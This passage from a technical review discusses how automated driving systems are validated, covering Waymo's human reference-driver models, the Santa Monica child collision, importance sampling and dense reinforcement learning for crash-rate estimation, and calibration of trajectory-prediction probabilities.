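The 896 runs with a braking car covered 28 combinations of speed and gap, with 32 runs each. As in the human data, response times rose with the initial gap and the modelled driver braked harder in more urgent situations. The model also predicts how often drivers will steer instead of braking, but no one has yet measured this in enough detail to check the prediction.

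The human data for the oncoming car come from *Looking for an out* (Johnson, Engström and colleagues, 2025), which used a driving simulator at the University of Leeds. The oncoming car steered towards the participant's lane at one of three angles, with the same initial time to collision each time. At the steepest angle, it crossed in front of the participant, and most people escaped towards the lane it had left. At the shallowest angle, it only partly entered the participant's lane, and people typically passed it on the shoulder side. At the medium angle, it headed straight for the participant, and most people crashed. The model also crashed at this angle, in 82.3% of runs.

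People took about 3.5 to 4.5 seconds to respond in these tests, several times the delay in the UN models. They had no obvious escape route, because the other driver might have carried on or turned back. *Benchmarking Driver Responses in Head-On Conflicts* (2026) describes the same pattern of drivers seeing the threat and waiting before they act. A general reaction time is therefore misleading for head-on conflicts.

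The model reproduced participants' typical response times but not their tendency to steer sooner at shallower angles. Schumann and colleagues suggest that many participants facing the steepest angle braked first and steered later, whereas the model relied more on steering.

The close match in crash rates is also weaker evidence than it appears. If 18 of 22 people had crashed, for instance, the true rate could be between about 61% and 93%. A model crash rate of 70% would have matched that result almost as well.

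The intersection is a better test because Schumann and colleagues did not adjust the model to it. The data came from a simulator study in Guelph, Canada, in which a car turned right on red into the participant's path. Both the participants and the model usually avoided the car when it had been waiting at the stop line, but often crashed when it drove through without stopping. The model's median response times were generally within 0.2 seconds of the participants'. About a tenth of the participants showed no noticeable reaction before hitting the car that didn't stop, possibly because they were distracted, which the model does not represent.

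Schumann and colleagues also removed parts of the model one at a time. Without the accumulation of surprise, it responded much too fast and avoided every collision with the car that didn't stop. It also avoided every collision when it predicted the other car's path without random variation, and nearly every one without the assumption that drivers follow traffic rules. The features that make the model behave like a human are therefore largely the same ones that cause its collisions. This is a strength in a model of human behaviour, but it raises a question about using the model as a standard.

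### Whether a typical driver can be the standard

Waymo presents ReD as a benchmark for a "careful and competent" driver, the standard in UN Regulation 157. But Schumann and colleagues adjusted the model to reproduce what participants typically did, and typical people are not necessarily competent in an emergency. If a reference driver crashes in 82% of medium incursions, an ADS that crashes in 80% of them passes, even though some participants avoided a crash.

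One defence is that the simulated driver, like NIEON, is sober and watching the road, which already makes it better than real drivers on average. But attention is only part of competence. An attentive novice can choose the wrong manoeuvre, and the trained drivers behind the Japanese reference model could presumably do better than volunteers in a simulator.

Schumann and colleagues' stronger defence is that avoiding more crashes in this test does not always mean driving better. Without random variation in its predictions, the model swerved early towards the opposite lane and avoided every oncoming car. This worked because none of them returned to its own lane. If one had, the early swerve could have caused a head-on collision.

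Whether swerving early or waiting causes fewer crashes depends on how often drifting drivers correct themselves. Suppose swerving early always avoids a crash when the other car keeps coming but causes one half the time when that car turns back. Suppose also that waiting leads to a crash in 82% of cases when the car keeps coming and never when it turns back. If 70% of drifting cars turn back, swerving early leads to a crash in 35% of cases and waiting in 25%. If only half turn back, swerving early leads to a crash in 25% of cases and waiting in 41%. Waiting is the better choice when more than about 62% turn back. All these numbers except the 82% are invented, but an assessor would need to measure the real rates before calling the human response competent.

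The limited search is harder to defend as part of a standard. When Schumann and colleagues had the model evaluate ten times as many plans, its crash rate in the medium incursion fell from 82.3% to 51.6%. It found a way to avoid the crash more often, with no extra information about the other car. An ADS that crashed in 60% of these incursions would pass against the original model and fail against the more thorough one. The developer therefore has to justify the size of the search, just as it has to justify NIEON's intercept.

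Moving from NIEON to ReD may relax the standard in ambiguous conflicts. NIEON is assigned the best of three manoeuvres after the fact, whereas ReD has to choose while the other driver's intentions are unclear. ReD is more realistic, but because its mistakes are too, the ADS can make more mistakes and still meet the standard.

With a range of reference drivers, the decision would not depend on a single version. ReD cannot yet provide that range because its response times vary less than people's. Schumann and colleagues attribute this to using one set of parameters for every run. Repeating the tests with parameters fitted to individual participants would show what share of attentive drivers avoids each conflict, and a regulator could then decide where in that range to set the threshold for competence. Independent researchers can run these tests because Waymo has released the research code under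 a non-commercial licence.

### The Santa Monica collision

On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during the morning drop-off. She had minor injuries. According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety*, the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her, whereas a fully attentive human in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph.

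The 14 mph figure comes from what Waymo calls its peer-reviewed model. In the statement as quoted in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, that phrase links to a September 2022 Waymo post on benchmarking. The model was almost certainly NIEON, since ReD appeared after that post.

A rough calculation shows how much the comparison depends on timing. It is an illustration, not a reconstruction of the crash. Assume that both drivers approach at a steady 17 mph (7.6 m/s) and brake immediately at 7.5 m/s². The distance covered under braking before the impact is

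(approach speed² − impact speed²) / (2 × 7.5).

This gives 3.37 metres for an impact at 6 mph and 1.24 metres for one at 14 mph. The difference of 2.13 metres takes 0.28 seconds at 17 mph, so on these assumptions the ADS began braking 0.28 seconds before the modelled human. This small difference in timing has a large benefit, because an impact at 14 mph has more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph.

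| When the modelled human brakes | Impact speed |
|---|---|
| 0.2 seconds earlier | 9 mph |
| As implied by Waymo's figure | 14 mph |
| 0.2 seconds later | 17 mph, with no braking before the impact |

The ADS performs better in all three cases, by 3 to 11 mph. A single figure of 14 mph does not show this range. Some attentive people might have matched the ADS. In the reaction-time distribution from the previous section, about one driver in seven responds at least 0.28 seconds sooner than average. That distribution describes responses to cut-ins, so it is only a rough guide to how people respond to a running child.

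### Slowing down before the hazard appears

In Axios' *Robot vs. human*, Phil Koopman objects that a careful and competent driver would have avoided the emergency by driving differently during the school drop-off or by taking another route. NIEON cannot be used to test this objection. If Waymo used it in the usual way, the modelled human also approached at 17 mph, so the comparison assumed that this speed was reasonable.

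The same illustration can show how much approach speed matters. If the modelled human needs 1 second to start braking after the child appears, an impact at 14 mph means the child came into view 8.8 metres before the point of impact. The table assumes she would still have been in the car's path at each speed.

| Approach speed | Result for the modelled human |
|---|---|
| 12 mph | Stops 1.6 metres short |
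| 15 mph | Hits the child at 8 mph |
| 17 mph | Hits the child at 14 mph |
| 25 mph | Hits the child at 25 mph, before braking begins |

Driving 2 mph slower helps this driver slightly more than responding 0.2 seconds sooner. On the same assumptions, if the ADS had approached at 15 mph, it would have stopped about a metre short and avoided the collision without reacting any faster.

The choice of reference driver can favour the ADS just as much, since the ADS can compare well with ordinary drivers and still fall short of a careful one. The speed limit was 25 mph, and a person driving at the limit would have hit the child far harder than the ADS did. Billy Riggs, who studies automated vehicles at the University of San Francisco, told KQED that Waymo's cars keep to the speed limit in school zones and many people don't.

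Waymo holds that ReD can also model how a competent driver anticipates risks and stays out of conflicts. The theory allows for this. *Resolving uncertainty on the fly* describes an earlier active inference model of adaptive driving, and Schumann and colleagues note that this model dealt with situations where something blocks the driver's view. A driver who thinks a child may be hidden behind a queue of cars has a reason to slow down before seeing the child.

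But the three tests of ReD against people all measure the response to a conflict that another vehicle creates, so they do not show that the model slows down by the right amount near a school. Schumann and colleagues also point out that looming only works for objects straight ahead, and that the model needs more visual cues to represent a pedestrian stepping into the road from the side. To answer Koopman, Waymo would have to add these cues, start the simulation well before the child appears, and compare the model's approach speed with that of careful drivers on similar streets.

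Federal investigators are examining how the car approached the scene as well as how it reacted. On 28 January 2026, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026) to determine whether the car showed appropriate caution, given the time of day and the children nearby. The evaluation also covers how Waymo intends its ADS to behave around schools and whether the ADS keeps to posted speed limits.

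The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is also investigating the crash. Its preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), places the crash in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet (12 metres) beyond the end of a 15 mph one. NHTSA had described the child as running out from behind a double-parked SUV, but video obtained by the NTSB shows five vehicles queuing at a stop sign. The child got out of the last one and crossed quickly in front of it, behind a large SUV. The difference matters for a model of anticipation because a queue of cars outside a school at drop-off time is a clear sign that children may be getting out.

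Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, told Axios that Waymo should release its video to show what the child was doing before she emerged. In September 2026, the NTSB was still investigating and had not determined a probable cause. NHTSA's recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, opened in November (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026), is separate from the Santa Monica case.

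## Estimating crash risk in simulated traffic

The number of crashes an ADS will have per million miles depends on both how often conflicts arise and how well the ADS handles them. Running the ADS and a reference driver through the same conflict shows only which of them handles it better. In simulation, how often conflicts arise depends largely on the driver models that control the surrounding traffic.

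### The risk formula

Analysts divide driving into types of scenario and add up the risk from each:

injury crashes per mile = Σ (occurrences of the scenario per mile) × P(crash | scenario) × P(injury | crash).

Without the last factor, the sum is the crash rate. The table applies the formula to an ADS, using invented figures.

| Scenario | Occurrences per million miles | Crash probability | Crashes per million miles | Injury probability per crash | Injury crashes per million miles |
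|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-in at 12 metres or more | 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 2% | 0.002 |
| Cut-in at less than 12 metres | 10 | 1 in 20 | 0.5 | 10% | 0.050 |
| Car ahead brakes hard | 200 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.2 | 5% | 0.010 |
| Total | | | 0.8 | | 0.062 |

Cut-ins at less than 12 metres make up about one in 10,000 of these events but cause 80% of the injury crashes. If they are actually twice as common as that, the total number of injury crashes rises by 80%.

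Simulated road users affect all three factors. They determine how often and how closely cars cut in. They affect the crash probability because the other driver may brake or abandon the manoeuvre, and the driver behind may fail to stop when the ADS brakes hard. They affect the injury risk because a driver who brakes before the impact makes it less severe. If a traffic model underestimates each factor by 30%, the estimated rate is 0.7³, or about a third, of the true rate.

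*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) points out that the ADS influences how often it meets each scenario. A vehicle that leaves a long gap ahead may attract more cut-ins than a human driver would, so recordings of human traffic can give the wrong frequency of cut-ins. Closed-loop simulation can account for this, but only if the simulated drivers respond to the gap as real ones do.

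The formula also assigns zero risk to any scenario missing from the list. Betschinske and colleagues think it is probably impossible to describe every possible influence on a real road. They assessed ten ways, including simulation, of reducing the distance that developers must drive to measure the remaining risk, and concluded that none could fully replace road driving.

Each factor has its own sampling error, and analysts can multiply upper limits for the factors to get an upper limit for the product. If each of two limits has a 2.5% chance of being too low, their product has at most a 5% chance of being too low. Suppose recordings covering 4 million miles contain 40 close cut-ins, and the ADS crashes in 50 of 1,000 simulated ones. The upper limits are 13.6 close cut-ins per million miles and a crash probability of 6.5%. Their product is about 0.9 crashes per million miles, compared with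 a best estimate of 0.5. This limit accounts for the small samples but not for simulated drivers who behave unrealistically.

### Simulating dangerous behaviour more often

Counting crashes in ordinary simulated traffic is slow because crashes are rare, as they are on the road. Estimating a small crash probability P to within 30%, with 90% confidence, takes about 30/P runs, enough to produce 30 crashes on average. If the ADS crashes in 5 of every million cut-ins, the analyst has to simulate about 6 million cut-ins.

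Importance sampling makes dangerous behaviour more common in the simulation, then corrects for the change. Let x stand for everything the surrounding drivers do in a run. Its probability is p(x) under the naturalistic model, which represents ordinary traffic, and q(x) in the altered traffic. Then

P(crash) = E_q[C(x) p(x)/q(x)] ≈ (1/n) Σ C(x_i) w_i, with w_i = p(x_i)/q(x_i),

where C is 1 if the run ends in a crash and 0 if it does not. The weight w_i reduces the contribution of each crash by as much as the test exaggerated the behaviour behind it.

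Suppose one in 10,000 cut-ins leaves a gap of less than 12 metres, and the ADS crashes in one in 20 of these and in no others. The analyst makes half of all simulated cut-ins this close. Of 10,000 runs, about 5,000 include a close cut-in and 250 end in a crash. Each crash has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimated crash probability is 250 × 0.0002/10,000, or 5 in a million. The same number of ordinary runs would contain one close cut-in on average and probably no crash.

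Any error in the tails of the naturalistic model carries over to the estimate. If real drivers cut in this closely once in 1,000 times, the 10,000 runs and the 250 crashes would be the same, but the correct weight would be 0.002 instead of 0.0002, and the crash probability would be ten times higher. Nothing in the simulation shows which weight is right. If the naturalistic model gives a behaviour a probability of zero, crashes caused by that behaviour have a weight of zero and add nothing to the estimate, however often the test produces them.

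Very uneven weights also make the estimate depend heavily on a few crashes. Suppose a test produces 100 crashes, of which 99 have a weight of 0.0001 and one has a weight of 0.05. That single crash supplies 83% of the estimate. The effective number of crashes, commonly measured as (Σw)²/Σw², is only 1.4, so the analyst should report it alongside the crash rate.

### Dense reinforcement learning

Importance sampling is difficult mainly because the tester must decide which behaviour to make more common. A run has many vehicles and hundreds of time steps, and its weight is the product of the probability ratios at every step. If the test doubles the probability of 20 actions, a run that contains all of them has a weight of about one millionth. An efficient test therefore changes only a few actions, at moments when they affect the chance of a crash.

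In 2023, Feng, Sun and colleagues, in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained a neural network to control these changes. Their method has since become a common way to speed up testing. It works as follows:

1. At each time step, the software estimates whether any surrounding car could soon cause a crash with the ADS.
2. If none could, every car follows the naturalistic model, and the training discards that time step.
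3. If one could, the network sets the probability that the most critical car makes the dangerous manoeuvre. The other cars keep following the naturalistic model.
4. When a run ends in a crash, the network receives a penalty that grows with the weight of the crash, because heavily weighted crashes make the estimate less precise.

The method is called "dense" because it keeps only the informative time steps. In a simpler task, where the network only had to cause crashes, Feng and colleagues discarded 99.3% of the steps. A network trained on all the steps failed to learn the task.

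The table gives the number of runs needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%. The last row is from a test in which a real car, running the open-source driving software Autoware, drove among virtual cars on a test track at the University of Michigan.

| Setting | Ordinary traffic | Trained traffic | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 metres per run | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
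| Three-lane highway, 25 km per run | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Roundabout in Germany | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

On the two-lane highway, the trained traffic caused crashes about 20,000 times as often as ordinary traffic but reduced the number of runs needed by a factor of only 2,100. With equal weights, about 9,400 runs would have been enough, so uneven weights made the test roughly ten times longer. More crashes do not necessarily improve the estimate. When Feng and colleagues trained the network on traffic that it controlled, crashes became more frequent, but the estimated crash rate was too low.

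Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, meaning that the expected result is the same as in naturalistic simulation. They compared the weighted results with 234 million ordinary runs, and the two agreed within the precision of the test. This confirms that the weighting works but cannot validate the driver model, because both sets of runs use the same one. In the highway version, for instance, surrounding cars never brake harder than 4 m/s² and complete every lane change in one second. An emergency stop at 8 m/s² by a car ahead cannot occur in either set, so the estimated crash rate leaves out this danger. The method itself allows a wider range of actions.

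### Why more runs do not fix the tail

Suppose an ADS brakes hard for a pedestrian, and the car behind hits it if the driver takes longer than 1.8 seconds to respond. Response times follow a lognormal distribution (their logarithms are normally distributed) with a median of 1.0 second and a log standard deviation of σ. The crash probability is then

P = 1 − Φ(ln 1.8/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

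| σ | Middle half of drivers | Crash probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.84 to 1.18 seconds | 0.9% |
| 0.30 | 0.82 to 1.22 seconds | 2.5% |
| 0.35 | 0.79 to 1.27 seconds | 4.7% |

The three distributions have the same median and differ by less than a tenth of a second at the quartiles, but the highest crash probability is five times the lowest. With 10,000 runs at σ = 0.30, the sampling error is √(0.025 × 0.975/10,000), or 0.16 percentage points. A million runs would reduce it to 0.016 points but would not show whether 0.30 is the correct value of σ.

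Better information has to come from data on drivers. The standard error of σ is about σ/√(2n), so 50 measured response times give a 95% interval of 0.30 ± 0.06 for σ, which corresponds to crash probabilities from 0.7% to 5.1%. Even with 1,800 measurements, the crash probability ranges from 2.1% to 2.9%.

The lognormal shape is also an assumption. If 2% of drivers are looking away and always respond too late, while the other 98% follow the distribution with σ = 0.30, the crash probability is 4.5% instead of 2.5%. A sample of 50 drivers has a 36% chance of including no distracted drivers.

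Extreme value analysis fits a distribution to the closest calls in recorded traffic and extrapolates to crashes, so it doesn't require a model of every driver. Betschinske and colleagues report that studies of this method matched crash statistics with far less driving than a standard test would require. But the results depended heavily on how the analysts measured closeness, so the method shifts uncertainty about the tail of the distribution to the choice of measure rather than removing it.

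### Reporting a range instead of one figure

Analysts can carry parameter uncertainty through to the crash rate with a nested simulation:

1. In the outer loop, draw one set of driver-model parameters jointly from the posterior distribution.
2. In the inner loop, simulate many events with those parameters and calculate the crash probability.
3. Repeat both loops, typically a few hundred times, to obtain a range of crash probabilities.
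4. Find out which parameters cause most of the spread, and collect more data on those.
5. Repeat the whole procedure with other plausible driver models, because the posterior assumes that the chosen one is right.

The inner loop must simulate enough events for each outer draw, or the analyst could mistake sampling error for parameter uncertainty. At a crash probability of 2.5%, 100 events give a sampling error of 1.6 percentage points. Using 10,000 events reduces the error to 0.16 percentage points, but 200 outer draws then require 2 million runs.

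Importance sampling can avoid most of this work. If the parameters change only how likely the surrounding drivers are to take each action, the analyst can simulate one set of events and reweight them for every outer draw. In the braking example, the analyst simulates a wide range of response times once, records which ones led to a crash, and reweights them for each value of σ. The simulated events must include plenty of slow responses, or a few crashes will dominate the result for large values of σ.

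The next table shows the result for the braking example with 50 measured response times. The standard errors are 0.042 for the log of the median and 0.03 for σ.

| What varies | 90% range of the crash probability |
|---|---|
| Sampling error only, with 10,000 runs | 2.2% to 2.8% |
| The median response time | 1.4% to 4.2% |
| σ | 1.0% to 4.6% |
| Both parameters | 0.8% to 5.4% |

If the safety target is 3%, an ADS with a reported estimate of 2.5% ± 0.3 appears to pass, but the full range is too wide to determine whether it does.

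Varying one parameter at a time, as in the table, is the simplest form of sensitivity analysis. It can miss parameters that matter only in combination, such as a long response delay and a short following gap. With many parameters, analysts often use a variance-based index,

S_i = Var(E[P | θ_i]) / Var(P),

which is the share of the variance in the crash probability P that would disappear, on average, if they knew parameter θ_i exactly. If the indices of independent parameters add up to much less than 1, combinations account for the rest.

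Sensitivity analysis must use the crash rate as its output. The Intelligent Driver Model's comfortable braking rate matters in a conflict but has little effect on average gaps, so an analyst who ranked the model's parameters by their effect on average gaps would leave it at its default value.

### Fitting vehicles and traffic flow together

A traffic model can reproduce individual drivers well and still produce too many or too few conflicts, because conflicts also depend on traffic density. Hu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A simulation platform calibration method for automated vehicle evaluation*, first adjust the number of vehicles entering each road until speed and density match a recorded drive. They then adjust the drivers' parameters to match following gaps, the space available in lane changes, and the number of cut-ins.

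The second stage starts with 20 parameters, each with four possible values. Testing every combination would take about a trillion simulations, so Hu and colleagues choose 64 combinations in which every value appears equally often. For each parameter, they compare the average accuracy at its four values, and they keep the ten parameters for which this average varies most. They then search for the best values of those ten with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best candidates.

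The method reduced the total error in vehicle behaviour by 83.5% compared with a method that fits only traffic flow, although the paper's conclusion gives 96.9% for the same comparison. The improvement came from lane changes and cut-ins, while following gaps did not improve by a statistically significant amount. Fitting driver behaviour also made the simulated traffic's speed and volume slightly less accurate.

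The size of the gain is unsurprising, because Hu and colleagues had fitted their method to four of the five measures of vehicle behaviour, while the rival method was not fitted to those four. The data come from a half-hour drive on 10 kilometres of expressway in Changchun, China, which is too short to show how often drivers cut in dangerously close.

Errors of 9% to 27% remained in the study's measures. Hu and colleagues cite earlier research in which a 20% error in reproducing interactions led to an error of up to 135% in the safety result. The 135% figure is a worst case from that earlier research and cannot be used as a conversion factor, but it shows that a fit that looks good for traffic planning can be too poor for estimating crashes.

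### Matching the simulated crash rate to real crashes

Another approach is to tune the traffic until simulated human drivers crash as often as real ones. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a two-part University of Michigan study from October 2026, does this by giving each simulated driver a small probability of temporarily overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles. These lapses lead to dangerous cut-ins, red-light violations and conflicts at roundabouts. The researchers adjust the error probabilities over repeated runs until the mix of crash types matches crash records. The simulated drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 for real drivers in Michigan.

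The researchers then tested Autoware in this traffic. Using importance sampling, they ran about 3,500 simulated trips around a route with junctions and roundabouts, which took 936 hours of computing. Autoware's estimated crash rate was 3,010 per million miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. The researchers gave Autoware the exact positions of other road users, so the estimate excludes crashes caused by detection errors.

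A simulation can match the real crash rate even if its drivers make mistakes more or less often than real ones. Suppose real drivers make 100 dangerous mistakes per million miles and the people around them fail to prevent a crash in 3% of cases, which gives three crashes. A simulation in which drivers make 300 mistakes over the same distance and the people around them fail to prevent a crash in 1% of cases also gives three. But an ADS that fails to prevent a crash after 10% of other drivers' mistakes would have 10 crashes per million miles in real traffic and 30 in the simulation.

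A threefold error could reverse the conclusion for a vehicle about as safe as a human driver, but it hardly matters for Autoware, whose crash rate would still be more than 300 times the human one. The researchers name simulating realistic human behaviour over long periods as one of the main unsolved problems.

The software also uses a driver model to choose which moments to make dangerous, by estimating whether a human-like driver in the ADS's place would be likely to crash. If an ADS fails in situations that people handle easily, the test does not deliberately make those situations more common, so it may need many more runs to measure how much they contribute to crash risk.

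### Finding failures and estimating their frequency

Adversarial tests search for situations in which the ADS fails, regardless of how often those situations occur. In the simpler task described earlier, Feng and colleagues trained a network to cause as many crashes as possible by controlling the eight cars nearest the ADS. In one case, three cars boxed the ADS in and caused a crash. If each car's action had a probability of one in 1,000 and the three were independent, the combination would occur once in a billion such moments. A test could produce this crash hundreds of times, yet the crash might add less risk on the road than a failure the test found only once.

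The Michigan study estimates a crash rate and separately tests competency in 14 types of scenario. Autoware passed six; a single collision is enough to fail a scenario. When a pedestrian crossed the road away from a crossing, Autoware hit the pedestrian in 79% of runs. This figure is not a crash rate because the researchers chose the cases by difficulty, taking more from the riskiest range and leaving out trivial and unavoidable ones.

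Adversarial crashes can also unfold unrealistically. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the other vehicles in two earlier generators mostly kept accelerating into the conflict, whereas real drivers increasingly brake. An ADS tested against such vehicles faces harder impacts and gets no help from the other driver in avoiding them.

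CrashSim, a crash generator, starts with a recorded traffic scene. A model that interprets images and text picks out a vehicle that could plausibly cause a crash, and the software retrieves a similar real crash from a library of reconstructions. A trajectory generator then adapts the timing and movements of that crash to the new scene. The simulated drivers still spend too little time trying to avoid the crash. Their emergency response took up 22% of the sequence leading to the collision, compared with 32% in real crashes and 12% when CrashSim's developers removed the retrieval step.

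CrashSim produces a mix of crash types close to the real one. Moving about 9% of its scenarios from one broad category to another would make the two distributions identical. Peng and colleagues used it to create more than 4,000 crashes and near-crashes, on which they tested five driving planners. The gap between the best and worst planners' scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.58, compared with 0.08 in ordinary traffic.

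Even a realistic mix of crashes is not enough to estimate a crash rate. The mix gives each type's share of all crashes, but the risk formula needs the frequency of each scenario in all driving, including driving without a crash. The mix also comes from human drivers' crashes, and an ADS may crash in different circumstances.

Developers can act on a failure without knowing how often it occurs. During the Michigan tests, Autoware stopped permanently in a small roundabout after a car entering it came slightly too close, and its developers fixed the fault after the researchers reported it. To estimate how much such a fix reduces the crash rate, the analyst must return to the naturalistic model to estimate how often real drivers enter a roundabout that way.

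## Predicting other drivers from inside the vehicle

An ADS has to choose its speed before the drivers around it act, so its predictor forecasts several possible paths for each nearby road user and gives each path a probability. It replaces the whole forecast about ten times a second. The planner, the software that chooses the ego vehicle's path, uses these forecasts to calculate a collision probability for each manoeuvre it evaluates. The scores that developers usually publish give little indication of whether the path probabilities are right.

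### From several paths to one decision

Many predictors describe the future as a mixture of paths. Path k has a probability p_k and a spread around it, which covers small differences in speed and position. The collision probability of a plan is then

P(collision | plan) = Σ p_k × P(collision | plan, path k).

Suppose a slower car is travelling in the next lane, 25 metres ahead of the ego vehicle. The predictor outputs two possible paths for the car, staying in its lane or cutting in. If the car cuts in, the probability of a collision is 3% if the ego vehicle holds its speed and 1% if it slows gently now. If the car stays in its lane, there is no collision. The developer assigns a penalty of 1 to slowing and 1,000 to a collision.

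| Probability of a cut-in | Expected cost of holding speed | Expected cost of slowing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.6 | 1.2 | Hold speed |
| 10% | 3.0 | 2.0 | Slow down |

Slowing down and holding speed have equal expected penalties when the probability of a cut-in is 5%. If the predicted probability is 2% but drivers cut in 10% of the time, the vehicle holds its speed and collides in 0.3% of these encounters, compared with 0.1% if it had slowed. The threshold also depends on the penalty the developer assigns to a collision. With a penalty of 10,000, the threshold falls to 0.5%, and the vehicle slows for many more cars that never cut in.

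Some planners use only the most probable path. Here they would hold speed in both cases, because the other car is at least 90% likely to stay in its lane. A contingency planner prepares a separate plan for each set of paths but keeps the plans identical at first, so the vehicle can wait for more evidence before committing to one.

### Why the usual scores miss the probabilities

The most common score is the average distance between the real path y and the closest of K guesses:

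minADE = min over k of (1/T) Σ ‖ŷ_k(t) − y(t)‖,

where T is the number of time steps. The probabilities do not appear in the formula. Two predictors that draw the same two paths get the same score, even if one gives the cut-in 2% and the other 10%. A model can also lower its error simply by making more guesses, as *Recent Advances in Multi-Agent Human Trajectory Prediction* (2025) points out.

Training a network for this kind of score can make its probabilities worse. *Rethinking Training & Inference for Forecasting* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to winner-take-all training, which gives credit only to the guess closest to the real path. This keeps the guesses varied but splits the probability of a common manoeuvre among many similar guesses. Suppose a driver has a 60% chance of turning right and a 40% chance of going straight, and the network spreads the right turn over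 30 paths at 2% each and the straight route over four paths at 10% each. The five most probable paths are then four straight ones and one right turn. A planner that keeps only these five and rescales their probabilities would put the chance of a right turn at about 5%.

Wu and colleagues tested predictors that produce 64 paths each. On nuScenes, a dataset from Boston and Singapore, they kept the five most probable paths from a predictor called Wayformer. The closest of the five ended 8.3 metres from the real end point on average. Merging all 64 paths into five groups reduced this error to 3.0 metres, so Wayformer had produced better paths but assigned them low probabilities. A short retraining step that shares credit among neighbouring paths reduced the original error from 8.3 to 5.7 metres. On Waymo's data, the same step reduced the error by only 6%, and the share of cases in which all five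 paths missed rose from 70% to 76%.

Some benchmarks do take probabilities into account. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), the Argoverse 2 benchmark adds a penalty of (1 − p)², where p is the probability of the closest path. With more than two paths, however, the true probabilities do not give the best score. If three distinct paths occur 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, the expected penalty is

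0.6(1 − p₁)² + 0.3(1 − p₂)² + 0.1(1 − p₃)²,

which is lowest at probabilities of 67%, 33% and 0%. A predictor can therefore improve its score by ruling out a cut-in that has a 10% chance of happening.

### What a validator should ask for

A validator should ask for predicted and observed frequencies for each type of manoeuvre, especially near the probabilities at which the planner changes its decision, which in the example are between about 1% and 10%. If the predictor gives a 2% chance of a cut-in on 200 independent occasions, about four cut-ins should follow. Twenty would suggest a true probability of 10%. Successive forecasts about the same car are not independent. The validator should also ask for a proper score, such as the log score, calculated from the whole predicted distribution.

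If the probabilities are wrong, developers can often correct them without retraining the network. *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty* (2026) describes methods that do this by using held-out data to adjust the model's output probabilities. Developers then need a fresh test set to check the corrected probabilities.

The planner acts on the collision probability, which can be inaccurate even when the path probabilities are well calibrated. *CoSel* (2026) checks both on 5,962 frames from two simulated towns. With the vehicle's own sensors, the path probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by 1.3 percentage points on average. To check the collision probability, the researchers sent 15 imaginary constant-speed trajectories through each frame and counted how many touched a recorded road user. The collision probability was off by 7.4 percentage points on average.

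The predicted risks were sometimes too high and sometimes too low. With roadside sensors added, trajectories with a predicted risk of 65% led to contact only 46% of the time, an overestimate that would make a vehicle too cautious. With only the vehicle's own sensors, 7.1% of the trajectories with a predicted risk of zero led to contact with another road user. Adding roadside sensors reduced that to 2.9%, so many of these contacts probably involved road users that the vehicle had not detected, and a better driver model would not have helped with those.

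### Better predictions without fewer collisions

The validator also needs to test how well a vehicle drives when its planner uses the predictions. In *Closing the Loop*, Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) connected several predictors to two planners and ran every combination through 50 interactive scenes from the nuPlan dataset, such as merges and pedestrian crossings. They had trained the predictors on four other datasets.

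| Predictor | Average error of the best of six guesses | Collisions, most-probable-path planner | Collisions, contingency planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge of the future | 0 m | 6 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| Wayformer | 0.87 m | 7 of 50 | 3 of 50 |
| MTR | 0.94 m | 6 of 50 | 4 of 50 |
| MTR-Mini (86% fewer parameters) | 0.98 m | 8 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| Autobot | 1.07 m | 7 of 50 | 4 of 50 |

The most accurate learned predictor did not lead to the fewest collisions with either planner. The predictors differed by only a few collisions, so the study does not show that the small model is safer than the large one. The choice of planner mattered more. Over all eight predictors, the most-probable-path planner collided in 55 of 400 runs and the contingency planner in 19. Even with perfect predictions, the most-probable-path planner collided in six scenes.

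Stable forecasts also helped the simpler planner. The most probable path that Autobot predicted often jumped from one forecast to the next, which made the vehicle change its plan and drive jerkily. With this planner, a predictor that only extrapolated each road user's movement led to a better overall driving score than Autobot did.

The surrounding traffic replayed its recorded paths, which isolates the predictor's effect but leaves out much of what happens in a real merge. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) reports a similar mismatch for a vehicle's own plans. The plans were closer to the human driver's path in runs that ended in a collision (median distance 1.2 metres) than in completed runs (2.0 metres).

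### Conformal prediction step by step

Conformal prediction puts a region around a forecast and guarantees how often the region will contain the outcome. It works with any predictor, however poor, because it uses only the size of past errors. For a 90% region around a car's position in two seconds' time, the steps are:

1. Collect 99 independent cases that the developer did not use to train the predictor.
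2. Measure the distance between the predicted and real positions in each case.
3. Sort the distances and take the one in place (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. Suppose it is 2.4 metres.
4. Draw a circle with a radius of 2.4 metres around each new prediction, and have the planner keep the ego vehicle out of it.

In general, with n held-out cases and an allowed miss rate of ε, the radius q is the error in place (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. The guarantee is

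P(new error ≤ q) ≥ 1 − ε,

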